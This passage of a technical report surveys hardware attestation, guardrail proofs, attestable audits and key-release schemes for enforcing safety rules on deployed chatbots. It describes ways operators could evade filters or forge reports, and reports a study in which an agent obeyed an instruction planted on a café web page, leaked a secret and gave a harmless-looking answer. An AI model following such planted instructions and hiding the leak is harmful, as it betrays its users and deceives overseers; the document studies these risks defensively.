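Here $d_i$ is a record, $i$ is its position in the dataset, $h$ turns the pair into a number and $q$ is a 2,048-bit prime. The product is the same whatever order the records are processed in. Including the position reveals whether the operator supplied a different record from the one the program asked for. The method can also cover weights too large to hold in memory.

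The table shows the running times, in minutes, that Chantasantitam and colleagues measured without and with PAL\*M. The times without it already include the overhead of running in a confidential virtual machine.

| Operation | Data held in memory | Data read from disk |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating an attribute's distribution | 339.1 → 339.2 | 331.7 → 577.0 |
| Training GPT-2 | 401.6 → 401.7 | 401.2 → 425.0 |
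| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 268.3 → 268.8 | 258.1 → 261.7 |
| Testing Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge | 7.7 → 7.9 | 7.8 → 8.8 |

Hashing a record from disk takes about 2.5 milliseconds whatever the task. This hardly matters in fine-tuning, where each record needs a lot of computation, but hashing takes up most of the running time when the program only collects statistics.

For chat, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B took 43 seconds with a proof and 15 without, while a session of 50 prompts took 256 seconds with a proof and 227 without. Hashing took 27 to 28 seconds in both cases, presumably because most of that time was spent on the 15-gigabyte model. A chat service should therefore hash the weights once and keep them in protected memory, rather than rehash them for every proof.

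Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with a formal verification tool. However, their prototype has only one GPU, and they leave training across many machines to future work. PAL\*M also can't show that a test was a good one, so a developer could choose an easy safety test and produce a valid attestation of the result.

### From source code to measurement

An auditor reads source code, but the processor measures the program built from it. The strongest link between the two is a reproducible build, in which anyone using the same source, compiler and libraries gets an identical program. The auditor can then build the program independently and calculate its measurement. Gloria Z notes that fully reproducible builds aren't yet the norm, because build processes often introduce small differences.

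The usual alternative is for a trusted builder, such as GitHub Actions, to build the program and sign a statement linking the result to a particular version of the source. SLSA, a framework for build security, sets out how to protect this process. The auditor has to trust the builder, but the operator can't substitute another program without being detected.

In WhatsApp's first version, someone compiled the bootloader by hand, and the deployment process fetched it from internal storage. Hess and colleagues concluded that a single engineer could have inserted malicious code that even Meta's security staff would be very unlikely to find. Meta now builds images automatically from recorded sources, which improves its internal control. But the images still weren't fully reproducible when the review ended, so outsiders couldn't confirm their security from source code alone.

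A public transparency log adds another check by recording every image an operator deploys. Cloudflare keeps the log for WhatsApp, and according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), it covers TEE images and hashes of the model's prompts. The app connects only to machines whose measurement has a signed proof from the log. Meta can still publish a malicious image, but it can't secretly use one on a few people, and researchers have a chance to find it.

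This works only if everyone checks the same log. WhatsApp's app originally accepted proofs from test logs that nobody monitored, but Meta has fixed this. Cloudflare could still show different people different histories, because the log's entries aren't linked. Hess and colleagues suggested including the previous entry's hash in each new one, so that two people who agree on the latest entry must also agree on everything before it. Meta considered the risk acceptable for now because the deception would require both companies to cooperate.

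### Private parts and updates

An operator doesn't have to publish everything. Meta planned to publish its virtual machine images but show weights and other private files only to outside reviewers under confidentiality agreements. Gloria Z suggests private weights may do little harm to an audit, since they are just numbers the program computes with. Private serving code is harder to accept, because it could contain a way around the filter.

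For the example rule, it would be sensible to publish the code that starts the machine, checks the weights, calls the filter and writes the count. The operator could keep the model's weights private. The filter's weights might also need to stay private, since publishing them could help people evade the filter, but the auditor should be able to test them. If the operator wants to keep its performance optimisations secret, the auditor must either inspect them confidentially or confirm that the published code controls all their inputs and outputs.

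Updates complicate this because every new image has a new measurement. If the image contains the registered model's hash, every new model requires a new image and a new reference value. The image could instead contain the regulator's public key and accept any model whose hash the regulator has signed. The operator could then change models without another review of the serving code. Fixed GPU reference values cause the same problem, since a new NVIDIA driver may require a new image.

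Old reference values also have to expire. In the first version of WhatsApp's system, an insider could have run an old image with a known flaw and still passed the check. Meta now makes the log's proofs for virtual machine images expire after three weeks, though Hess and colleagues had suggested 24 hours. A regulator should also be able to withdraw a reference value immediately.

### A checklist of failures

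Many of these failures leave the attestation report looking normal. Trail of Bits therefore recommends negative testing, in which testers break something on purpose and see whether the system notices. An auditor could run these tests before approving an image:

| Failure | What the verifier sees | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A setting is outside the measurement | A valid report | Change the setting; the measurement should change or the launch should stop |
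| The server ignores a failed weight check | A valid report | Change one byte of the weights; the service should not start |
| The weight hash omits file names | The registered hash | Rename a file without changing the alphabetical order; the hash should change |
| Nobody checks the GPUs | A valid processor report with GPU results missing | Turn off one GPU's confidential mode; the service should not start |
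| A request goes to the wrong kind of machine | Valid reports from every machine | Send filter traffic to the model's machine; the connection should fail |
| The image doesn't match its source | A measurement that matches the log | Rebuild the image independently and compare |
| The operator runs an outdated image | A valid report, if the old reference value still counts | Present a withdrawn image; the verifier should reject it |
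| The log shows people different histories | A valid proof from the log | Compare copies of the log held by different auditors |
| The approved list is out of date | A failed check on an honest server | Compare the rejected measurement with the latest reviewed release |

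## Tying each answer to an approved filter or an audited model

A user who has checked a server's attestation report, and whose encrypted connection ends inside that server, knows where the answers come from but can't prove it to anyone else. Suppose a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice and the patient sends a regulator a copy of the conversation. The operator can deny that its server wrote the advice. A patient who uses the chatbot through a messaging app has even less evidence, because their phone never connects to the attested server.

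The patient needs an attestation report that covers this particular answer and that anyone can check later. An ordinary signature from the operator wouldn't settle the dispute because, as *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out, a signed receipt is only a statement by the party suspected of cheating.

### Putting the answer into the report

The program can use the 64 free bytes in AMD's report to cover one answer. Asad and colleagues describe putting the hash of a longer document in this field, and here the document is the prompt $x$ together with the answer $r$:

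$$d = H(x, r)$$

The hardware then signs a report containing both $d$ and the program's measurement. After the usual checks on the report, the patient or the regulator recalculates $d$ from the saved conversation. If anyone has changed a word of the prompt or the answer, the hashes won't match.

The hardware signs whatever the program puts in the field. If the program hashed any text the operator gave it, the operator could get valid reports for invented answers. An auditor therefore has to confirm from the source code that the program hashes only prompts it received and answers it produced.

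*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes a small test of this method using a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that signs measurements. Verification failed when the testers presented a genuine signed statement with a different outcome. The paper also notes that language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the proof links an answer to an attested machine but doesn't show that the model would give the same answer again. An operator who relays the answers could presumably ask the same question ten times and pass on the answer it preferred with a valid report.

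### Proof-of-Guardrail

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (March 2026), Jin, Duan and colleagues applied the method to filters for AI agents, which they call guardrails. AI agents are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with tools such as web search.

In the threat model, the developer of an online agent claims to run a well-known public filter but skips it, alters it or sets it up badly. The developer won't let anyone inspect the agent, because its instructions are a trade secret. The design doesn't try to hide users' messages from the developer, who often passes them to the agent anyway.

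The solution is to put the secret agent inside a public wrapper:

1. A TEE loads and measures the wrapper, a program that contains the filter and its settings. Anyone can read its source code.
2. The developer loads the secret agent into the wrapper.
3. The agent can reach a language model only through a relay inside the TEE, which applies the filter to the agent's inputs, tool calls and answers.
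4. The wrapper hashes the user's message and the final answer, and gets a fresh attestation report containing the hash.
5. The user checks the report against the wrapper's published code.

The user learns that this filter ran before this answer, and the agent's instructions stay private.

Jin and colleagues built the system with the open-source agent OpenClaw and AWS Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE. Amazon's own hypervisor isolates the enclaves, so users must trust Amazon. The system used two filters: Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a program that picks out factual claims and checks them by searching the web. The table shows average times.

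| Step | Without a TEE | In the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Answering messages from a toxicity dataset | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Answering factual questions | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Creating a report took another 98 ms, and checking it took 5 ms. Jin and colleagues attribute the 25 to 38% increases to encryption and to network relays in the TEE. The percentages are rough because individual times varied widely, with a spread of 1,663 ms either way around the 2,828 ms average, for instance.

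The machine running the TEE cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run OpenClaw. The TEE needs a larger machine because it keeps the whole system, including a Linux kernel, in memory. Running it for 30 days would cost about $138 instead of $7.50, which is a small expense for most companies but might put off a hobbyist.

Jin and colleagues also simulated tampering. They changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the answer in another 100, and the check caught every change. This confirms that the hashes and signatures work, but a dishonest developer would probably try to fool the filter instead of tampering.

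The prototype also has a gap that a regulator would need to close. The wrapper called Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter instead of running it in the TEE, so the proof shows that the wrapper requested a safety check, but the company hosting the filter could have substituted a cheaper model. Jin and colleagues let users decide whether to trust such outside services. A rule that requires an approved filter should also require the filter's weights to be on an attested machine.

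The other gap is that the attestation report in a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram covers the answer but not the question. A user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token, and the agent advises against it. Someone could later present that "no" as the reply to a different question. Including the prompt in the hash prevents this, but a bot that relays the answer can still alter it if the user never checks the report.

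### What a valid proof leaves open

In tests by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe messages. The other 46% would get past the filter, and each could come with a valid proof. Of the messages the filter flagged, 41% were safe.

These rates are for one filter on one dataset, ToxicChat, which consists of users' messages to a chatbot. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results for two newer open filters. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe messages a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The newer filters scored 79 to 80% on ToxicChat, while Llama Guard 3 had scored 56%, though the two teams may have tested differently. On a harder internal test, where a filter had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once, the newer filters were right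 only 44 to 46% of the time. A rule should therefore specify a test and a minimum score as well as a filter.

Users also need a way to challenge false alarms, which is difficult if nobody at the company can read their messages. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about running safety filters with confidential computing and remote attestation, Tetali lists appeals among the challenges. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, calls the field an open area of exploration.

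Because the filter is public, a malicious developer can privately try different wordings until a harmful answer gets through, rather than relying on the filter's ordinary mistakes. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting valid proofs. They warn that proof of a guardrail "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". Keeping the filter's weights secret would make this harder, but developers could still test wordings by sending messages to their own agents.

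The secret agent might also attack the wrapper. If it can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the filter without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest fixing any flaws in the wrapper and allowing only text instructions in the secret part.

An agent can take a harmful action and still give a harmless answer. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a made-up secret, told it not to share the secret with outside services, and then asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address, and the agent obeyed. Its answer mentioned only the opening hours, so a hash of that answer would not reveal the leak.

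Before the CORDE system sends a request, it records the request's contents, recipient and stated reason in a tamper-evident log that the user can read. On 723 test tasks averaging 18.5 outside calls each, logging added 0.44% to the running time. CORDE didn't stop the leak, but the user could find it in the log. A similar log could record exactly what a wrapper sent to a filter hosted elsewhere, but not which model the host ran.

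### Attestable Audits

A regulator can also test a model in advance and then make sure that users get the model that passed. The developer may refuse to give the auditor its weights, while the auditor may refuse to reveal the test questions in case the developer trains the model on them. *Attestable Audits* proposes a TEE as neutral ground and divides the work into three stages:

1. *Prepare* (optional). The developer sends an encrypted model to a TEE. The TEE makes a quantized copy, hashes both versions and publishes an attestation report linking the two hashes. A machine with little memory can then audit the smaller copy.
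2. *Audit*. The developer and the auditor check a new TEE's report, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the model and test code from interfering with the rest of the system. It publishes one overall result, with a report linking that result to the hashes of the model and the test, and shuts down.
3. *Inference*. Another TEE downloads the earlier reports, loads the model and stops if the model's hash doesn't match. The user sends an encrypted prompt and gets back an answer with a report covering the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

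The user learns which audited model wrote the answer and how that model scored, without seeing its weights or the test questions. If the answer is harmful, the user can give the report to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

Anyone implementing the design should check that the signature covers the audit result. According to the description, the audit report includes the result, but the published pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the test. A system built from that pseudocode would let someone publish a false score next to a genuine report.

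The preparation stage also lets a developer serve the full model based on an audit of its quantized copy. *Attestable Audits* treats the copy as a valid approximation, but quantization can change a model's behaviour. Copies at three levels of precision each gave 10 to 12 toxic answers to 500 prompts, which is too few to show whether precision matters. Auditing the weights that users will get would be safer.

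The prototype ran a quantized version of Llama 3.1 8B on AWS Nitro Enclaves. It used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, MMLU (general knowledge), XSum (summarising) and ToxicChat. For comparison, the researchers ran the same model on an ordinary machine with the same number of processor cores, and an unquantized version on a GPU.

| | TEE, no GPU | No TEE, no GPU | No TEE, with GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
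| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries on XSum | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Inference in the *Attestable Audits* prototype's TEE cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The paper reports a ratio of 21.7, but the figures in its table show that this compares the GPU with the ordinary machine. At 1.84 tokens per second, a typical 38-token summary took about 20 seconds, which is tolerable for an occasional audit but far too slow for a public chatbot.

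The prototype had no accelerator because its TEE could run models only on ordinary processor cores. The researchers chose this basic TEE to show that the design doesn't depend on special hardware. They noted that NVIDIA's H100 could run larger models in confidential mode, but not across several GPUs. They expected a production version with confidential GPUs to have an overhead as low as fivefold.

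### Versions that run on GPUs

In 2026, several teams moved parts of these designs onto confidential GPUs. For example, a verifier could use PAL\*M's proofs to match the model hashes and link a user's answer to an earlier audit.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) carried out the audit stage with a commercial model. Working with the non-profit evaluator AVERI and the benchmark developer MLCommons, they tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100, using safety prompts that no model had processed before. They also ran a test with Singapore's AI safety institute on harmful content specific to that country. The setup kept Google's weights private and hid the evaluators' prompts from Google. However, the evaluators couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation reports, so the evaluators had to trust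 the company from which they were hiding the prompts. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that some code was closed to inspection.

The parties to the test receive the result, but the design does not link it to the answers Gemini's users later receive. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay such audits more than computing costs do.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a system on an H100 that keeps people's private data out of a model's answers. For each answer, one signed statement links the model, its system prompt, the user's input and the output. Another records the verdict of a second model that checks the output for leaks. A regulator could use the same structure for a safety filter, which would give users proof that the filter ran and of what it decided.

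In the question-answering test, hashing and hardware attestation added only 0.07 to 0.13% to the running time. But the checking model took 8.6 seconds per answer, while the main model took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to write one. If the checking model found a leak, rewriting the answer took another 29.4 seconds.

Duddu and He reduced the cost of attestation further by letting one hardware report cover many answers. With four users, the system hashes each user's question and answer into a value $L$, then combines the values in pairs:

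$$\text{root} = H(H(L_A, L_B), H(L_C, L_D))$$

The hardware signs only the root. User C receives $L_D$ and $H(L_A, L_B)$, which is enough to recalculate the root and compare it with the signed one. If each $L$ also includes a random value, C can't use these hashes to guess what the others wrote.

The TEE can instead create its own signing key, get one hardware report for that key, and sign every answer with the key. This cut attestation overhead by a factor of about 24 in the same test. Anyone who stole the key could sign invented answers, so rules should require such keys to expire quickly.

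*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a similar method on Amazon's TEE without a GPU. Checking the attestation and setting up the connection happen once per session, and each took under 5 ms in 95% of cases. The attested machine passed text from GPT-5.5 to the user as it arrived and sent the signed record at the end, whereas Jin and colleagues had held back each answer until it was complete to make filtering simpler. Because the attested Amazon machine only forwards requests to the model's provider, the record doesn't prove which model the provider ran.

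A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights, which would remove the need to trust the hardware. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the most efficient earlier system takes about 71 to 93 times as long to create a proof as the model takes to process the prompt. Such systems also simplify the model's arithmetic, so their proofs cover a modified version of the model. Attestation takes far less computation, but it requires trust in the chip manufacturer and works only on GPUs with a confidential mode.

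### Choosing a filter proof or an audit proof

With Proof-of-Guardrail, a developer can change the model or its instructions at any time, and the proofs will still pass as long as the approved filter runs. Jin and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage over repeating an audit, but the proof reveals very little about the model behind the filter. Attestable Audits identifies the exact model, so any change to the weights requires a new audit. It does not check individual answers for harm.

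A rule-maker should choose a filter proof for rules against particular kinds of content, such as instructions for self-harm. This kind of proof also suits companies that build chatbots on another developer's closed model, because they can't hash weights they don't have.

An audit proof is better when no filter could determine compliance from a single answer. For example, a regulator might require a hospital's model to miss fewer than 2% of dangerous drug interactions on a standard test. The audit should use the same system prompt as the hospital's chatbot, and the report on each answer should include that prompt's hash, as reports do in Duddu and He's work.

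The example rule requires both a registered model and an approved filter, so operators would need to combine the designs. On one attested machine, the measured program could check the model's hash against the register and the model's audit result, run the filter alongside the model, and sign the prompt, the answer and the filter's result together. If Duddu and He's timings are a guide, users would wait far longer for the filter than for the proof.

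## Withholding weights and service from machines that fail the check

Withholding a model's decryption key can stop a chatbot from running without its filter, whereas fining the operator doesn't. In attested key release, the operator receives only encrypted weights, and a key service sends the key only to a TEE whose attestation report satisfies a policy.

### How the key reaches the machine

The 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic sets out the procedure as a reference design, not a finished product. Applied to the example rule, it would work like this:

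1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays in the key service. The operator can keep the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key in ordinary storage.
2. The developer gives the key service a policy that accepts only the image containing the approved filter.
3. The operator starts that image in a TEE. The image contains no secrets, so auditors can inspect all of it.
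4. The program in the TEE creates a temporary key pair and requests an attestation report that includes the temporary public key.
5. The key service checks the report against the policy. If the report passes, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering users.

The operator's own software carries these messages, because the TEE has no other connection to the outside. The operator can block them but can't read the data key, because the private half of the temporary key pair never leaves the TEE. If the report didn't include the temporary public key, the operator could forward a genuine report and ask for the data key to be encrypted with its own public key instead.

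The policy must also identify the exact program that will use the weights. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how the company added key release to C8s. Containers on one C8s machine share a launch measurement, so a key service that checked nothing else would give any of them the others' secrets. C8s now releases a key only to a specific container image with specific start-up options. On a chatbot server, this would stop an operator from running the approved program with an option that turns off the filter.

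### Renewing and revoking access

Once the TEE has the key, the weights stay decrypted in its memory, so the machine can keep running the model even if an auditor later withdraws approval of the filter. A stop order would be unreliable because the operator controls the network and could block it. Instead, the approved program should need regular permission to continue, and should delete the weights if permission doesn't arrive.

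Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes AIGovTool, an early prototype that worked in a similar way. The start-up built it with the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. AIGovTool let a "custodian" lease a model to a "borrower", who ran it on an Intel SGX machine. The machine started without the model, and the custodian's server sent the weights only after checking the attestation report. Before every answer, the program in the TEE checked with the custodian that the user had queries left. If the custodian shut down its server, the program stopped answering queries.

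The demonstration used COVIDNet, a small medical model, and Mithril no longer maintains the underlying software. But blocking the connection didn't help the borrower avoid the off-switch, because the program treated a missing reply as a denial of permission.

If a machine must get approval from the key service before every answer, it needs a constant connection. A lease covering many answers would be more practical, and counting answers avoids the need for a trustworthy clock, which many TEEs lack. Suppose each lease allows 10,000 answers and the program renews it when 5,000 remain. A machine that loses approval can then give at most 10,000 more answers, and an approved machine can give at least 5,000 during an outage of the key service. A longer lease would make outages less disruptive but revocation slower.

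### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for key release. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard is for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure. Once the weights leave the developer's data centre, a contract alone can't technically stop the customer from misusing them.

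The exchange follows the procedure above, with a nonce in each report. The policy can also require GPU evidence. The developer can withdraw access if the agreed conditions change.

OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence, because it runs the key service and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 checks in the accompanying test suite also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Pogorelec points out that passing them shows the code's logic works, but a developer still has to test the actual machines. The standard also can't detect an attacker who signs false reports with a key stolen from a real chip.

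### Who holds the key

Whoever controls the key service decides which software may run the model and can cut off every machine that depends on it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the service:

- *The cloud provider's key service, in the developer's account.* This is the most convenient choice because some of these services can already check attestation reports. But an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the policy and decrypt the weights.
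- *The developer's own server.* An intruder in the cloud account can no longer change the policy. However, the developer has to protect the keys and check reports correctly, which is easy to get wrong, as WhatsApp's app showed when it accepted old reports.
- *Inside the TEE.* The key is created there and never leaves, which RAND's guidance effectively requires for models that need protection from the most capable attackers. This is hard to build because some TEEs have no confidential storage that survives a restart.

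These arrangements are meant to stop theft of the weights, and none gives a regulator direct power. A developer might keep releasing keys to a profitable customer that breaks the rules. The regulator could hold the key instead, but then it could decrypt the weights and would become an attractive target for thieves.

A better option would be to split the key between them:

$$K = K_1 \oplus K_2$$

The developer holds $K_1$, a random string as long as the key $K$, and the regulator holds $K_2$. Neither string alone reveals anything about $K$, but a TEE that receives both can calculate $K = K_1 \oplus K_2$ by comparing them bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 elsewhere. The regulator can block a non-compliant machine by withholding $K_2$, without being able to read the weights.

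Splitting the key works only if the operator has no other copy of the model. Many large developers serve their own models, so they already have the unencrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for the most dangerous models, developers could destroy the unencrypted copies after training or do the training inside a TEE. But a regulator can't easily confirm that a developer has deleted every copy. Key release therefore suits hospitals, cloud hosts and other licensees better than developers who host their own models, and it has no effect on weights that are already public.

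### What confidential GPUs cost to run

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured how much confidential computing slows a model down. The tests ran on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and an Intel processor. Each workload ran both with and without confidential computing, using the same disks and GPUs.

| Workload | Model | GPUs | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
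| Standard serving software, 16 to 64 requests at once | Qwen3-8B | 1 | 34–39% |
| Patched software, 1 to 32 requests at once | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | Under 1% |
| 32 requests at once, long answers | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 | 1.5% |
| 32 requests at once, long answers | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 2.8–3.6% |
| 32 requests at once, 32,000-token prompts | Qwen3.5-397B | 8 | 1.9% |

The MiniMax tests used prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. A token is a word or part of a word.

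Most of the loss with standard software came from how that software was written. In confidential mode, it waited for each token to travel back from the GPU before starting the next step, which left the GPU idle. The patched version copies tokens in the background. Each instruction sent to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a synthetic test with 181 instructions per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long. Bundling the instructions reduced the ratio to 1.04.

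Encrypting traffic between GPUs reduced their bandwidth by about 10 to 18%, a loss that better software can't remove. It matters most while the GPUs are processing a prompt. With eight GPUs and 1,024-token prompts, MiniMax lost 14.4% of its throughput when answers were 256 tokens long but only 1.1% when they were 2,048. A chatbot that gives short answers should therefore lose more throughput than the table suggests. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput.

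Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange more data. The benchmark's summary lists a slowdown of 10 to 13% for eight GPUs, but in one test with lower-precision arithmetic, each training step took 24% longer.

Confidential AI, which published the benchmark, sells this kind of hosting, so it has an interest in low figures. The benchmark also leaves out the time needed for attestation and for starting a confidential virtual machine. Loading the weights is also slower, at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6, so a 100-gigabyte model would take about 29 seconds to load instead of two. This matters little unless the machine restarts often.

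### Chips that enforce rules themselves

Several proposals would withhold computing power instead of a particular model, so they could affect an operator who has stolen the weights or downloaded a public model.

A chip that needs a time-limited licence would run at full speed only while the licence was valid. The chip would store the licensing authority's public key and accept only licences signed for that chip. It could count its own operations and slow down when the allowance ran out. But the chip couldn't distinguish a registered chatbot from an illegal one, so the authority would need other evidence, such as attestation reports, before renewing the licence.

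A compliance-locked chip would check the work itself and refuse anything that broke the rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes a milder version, in which chips would limit the computing available to programs without attestation, and lists it as a defence against people who retrain a model to remove its safeguards. But it also cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. A limit high enough for ordinary work would hardly prevent that. Such a limit seems more useful against large training runs or services with millions of users.

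Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would add a secure device next to the AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses devices of this kind that intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with what the operator has declared. Because the rules would be in updatable software, a regulator wouldn't need a new chip for every new rule. Some versions could be added to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

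Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to circumvent both on-chip and add-on measures until researchers make substantial progress. For example, nobody can yet reliably confirm from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran only the declared workload.

| Measure | What a machine that fails the check loses | What is available |
|---|---|---|
| Attested key release | The weights of one model | Deployable on existing confidential processors and GPUs |
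| Leases and query limits | Continued use of those weights | Deployable as measured software; Mithril built a small prototype |
| Time-limited chip licences | Some or all of the chip's speed | Not in use; strong protection from tampering would probably need new chips |
| Compliance-locked chips | The ability to run forbidden work | Needs research and new chips |
| FlexHEG | Permission to run or communicate, if the device can enforce rules | Needs research; the strongest versions need new hardware |

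### Location checks and the US Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring security measures for exported AI chips through the Chip Security Act, which aims to detect chips that smugglers have diverted to China. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. The next day, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the bill included the Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

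The requirements have become more flexible since lawmakers introduced the bill. The original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required chips to have location verification within 180 days. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, that would give the Commerce Department a year to issue a rule. Exporters could satisfy the rule with on-site inspections, periodic statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or location checks by "ping". Huizenga calls the company statements "attestations", but they don't have to involve evidence signed by hardware.

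In a ping-based check, a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the chip's distance $d$ has an upper limit:

$$d \leq \frac{ct}{2}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the round-trip time. A reply within 4 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer, as long as no other device can sign for it.

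The industry disagrees about whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA representatives had privately said the tracking was feasible. NVIDIA never put this in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment, so Foster's account is only modest evidence.

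The Act would do little to help enforce a rule on chatbots, even if Congress passed it. The June version covers the location of chips, not the software they run, and exempts chips in the United States. It also doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches, geofencing (which disables a chip outside an approved area) or physical changes to hardware. A failed location check could lead to an investigation and penalties, but the chip would keep working.

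### Lock-in, outages and abuse

If a key policy accepts only certain hardware, anyone who wants to run the model must buy or rent that hardware. This could shut out users, especially in poorer countries. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. Gomes warns that restricting access without providing an alternative could push people towards unsupervised services. Gomes still supports chip-level attestation if it comes with wide access to open models and an international institution to oversee it.

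Rule-makers can reduce lock-in by specifying security properties instead of brands, so that any manufacturer can qualify. OPAQUE's tests on AMD and Intel servers suggest this is feasible for processors. But the only GPU it reports using is from NVIDIA, so an open standard doesn't yet give customers much choice of accelerator.

Key services can also fail. In Mithril's prototype, switching off one server stopped every answer, which would be unacceptable for a hospital that relied on the model. Leases help with short outages and backup servers with longer ones. But leases can conflict with security. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights, and a service that is usually offline can't renew leases every few hours.

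The regulator could also divide the key into three shares, any two of which could recover it. If the developer, the regulator and an independent body each held one, the service could keep running even if one of them failed or withheld its share. But the regulator would lose its veto, because the other two could release the key without it. That seems acceptable for a chatbot that hospitals depend on, but for a model that could help someone build a weapon, a regulator would probably prefer the two-part key and accept the risk of outages.

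The most serious objection is that whoever sets the policy could abuse it. A developer could refuse keys to a competitor's cloud, or a government could approve only software that reports on critics of the government. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could centralise information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would protect against one rogue official or company, but not against a government that controls all the parties.

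Location checks raise a similar surveillance concern. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that ping-based checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. A ping doesn't reveal anyone's prompts, but Huizenga's text would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Whether that is acceptable depends on who can see the record and what else they may use it for.

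Publishing every change to a key policy in a public log would make abuse easier to detect. An operator that lost access could then show a court which condition had changed, when, and whether its competitors had to meet it too.

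## Deciding whether to believe the hardware's signature

An attestation report can be trusted only if the key that signed it has stayed secret. An operator with a copy of a chip's signing key could run an unregistered model with no filter and still sign a report containing the approved measurement. The nonce, certificates and reference values would all match, and a key service would release the weights.

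Commercial TEEs are meant to protect these keys from hostile software. They offer much less protection against someone who can open the machine, and the operator that a regulator distrusts often owns it.

### What physical access allows

AMD designed SEV-SNP on the assumption that whoever hosts the machine won't physically attack the chip. Asad and colleagues point out that in a public cloud, the host usually also runs the hypervisor, which the design treats as hostile. A cloud customer can accept this because a large provider that tampered with its own servers would lose far more in business than it could gain. The assumption is weaker for a chatbot operator that saves money by turning off the filter.

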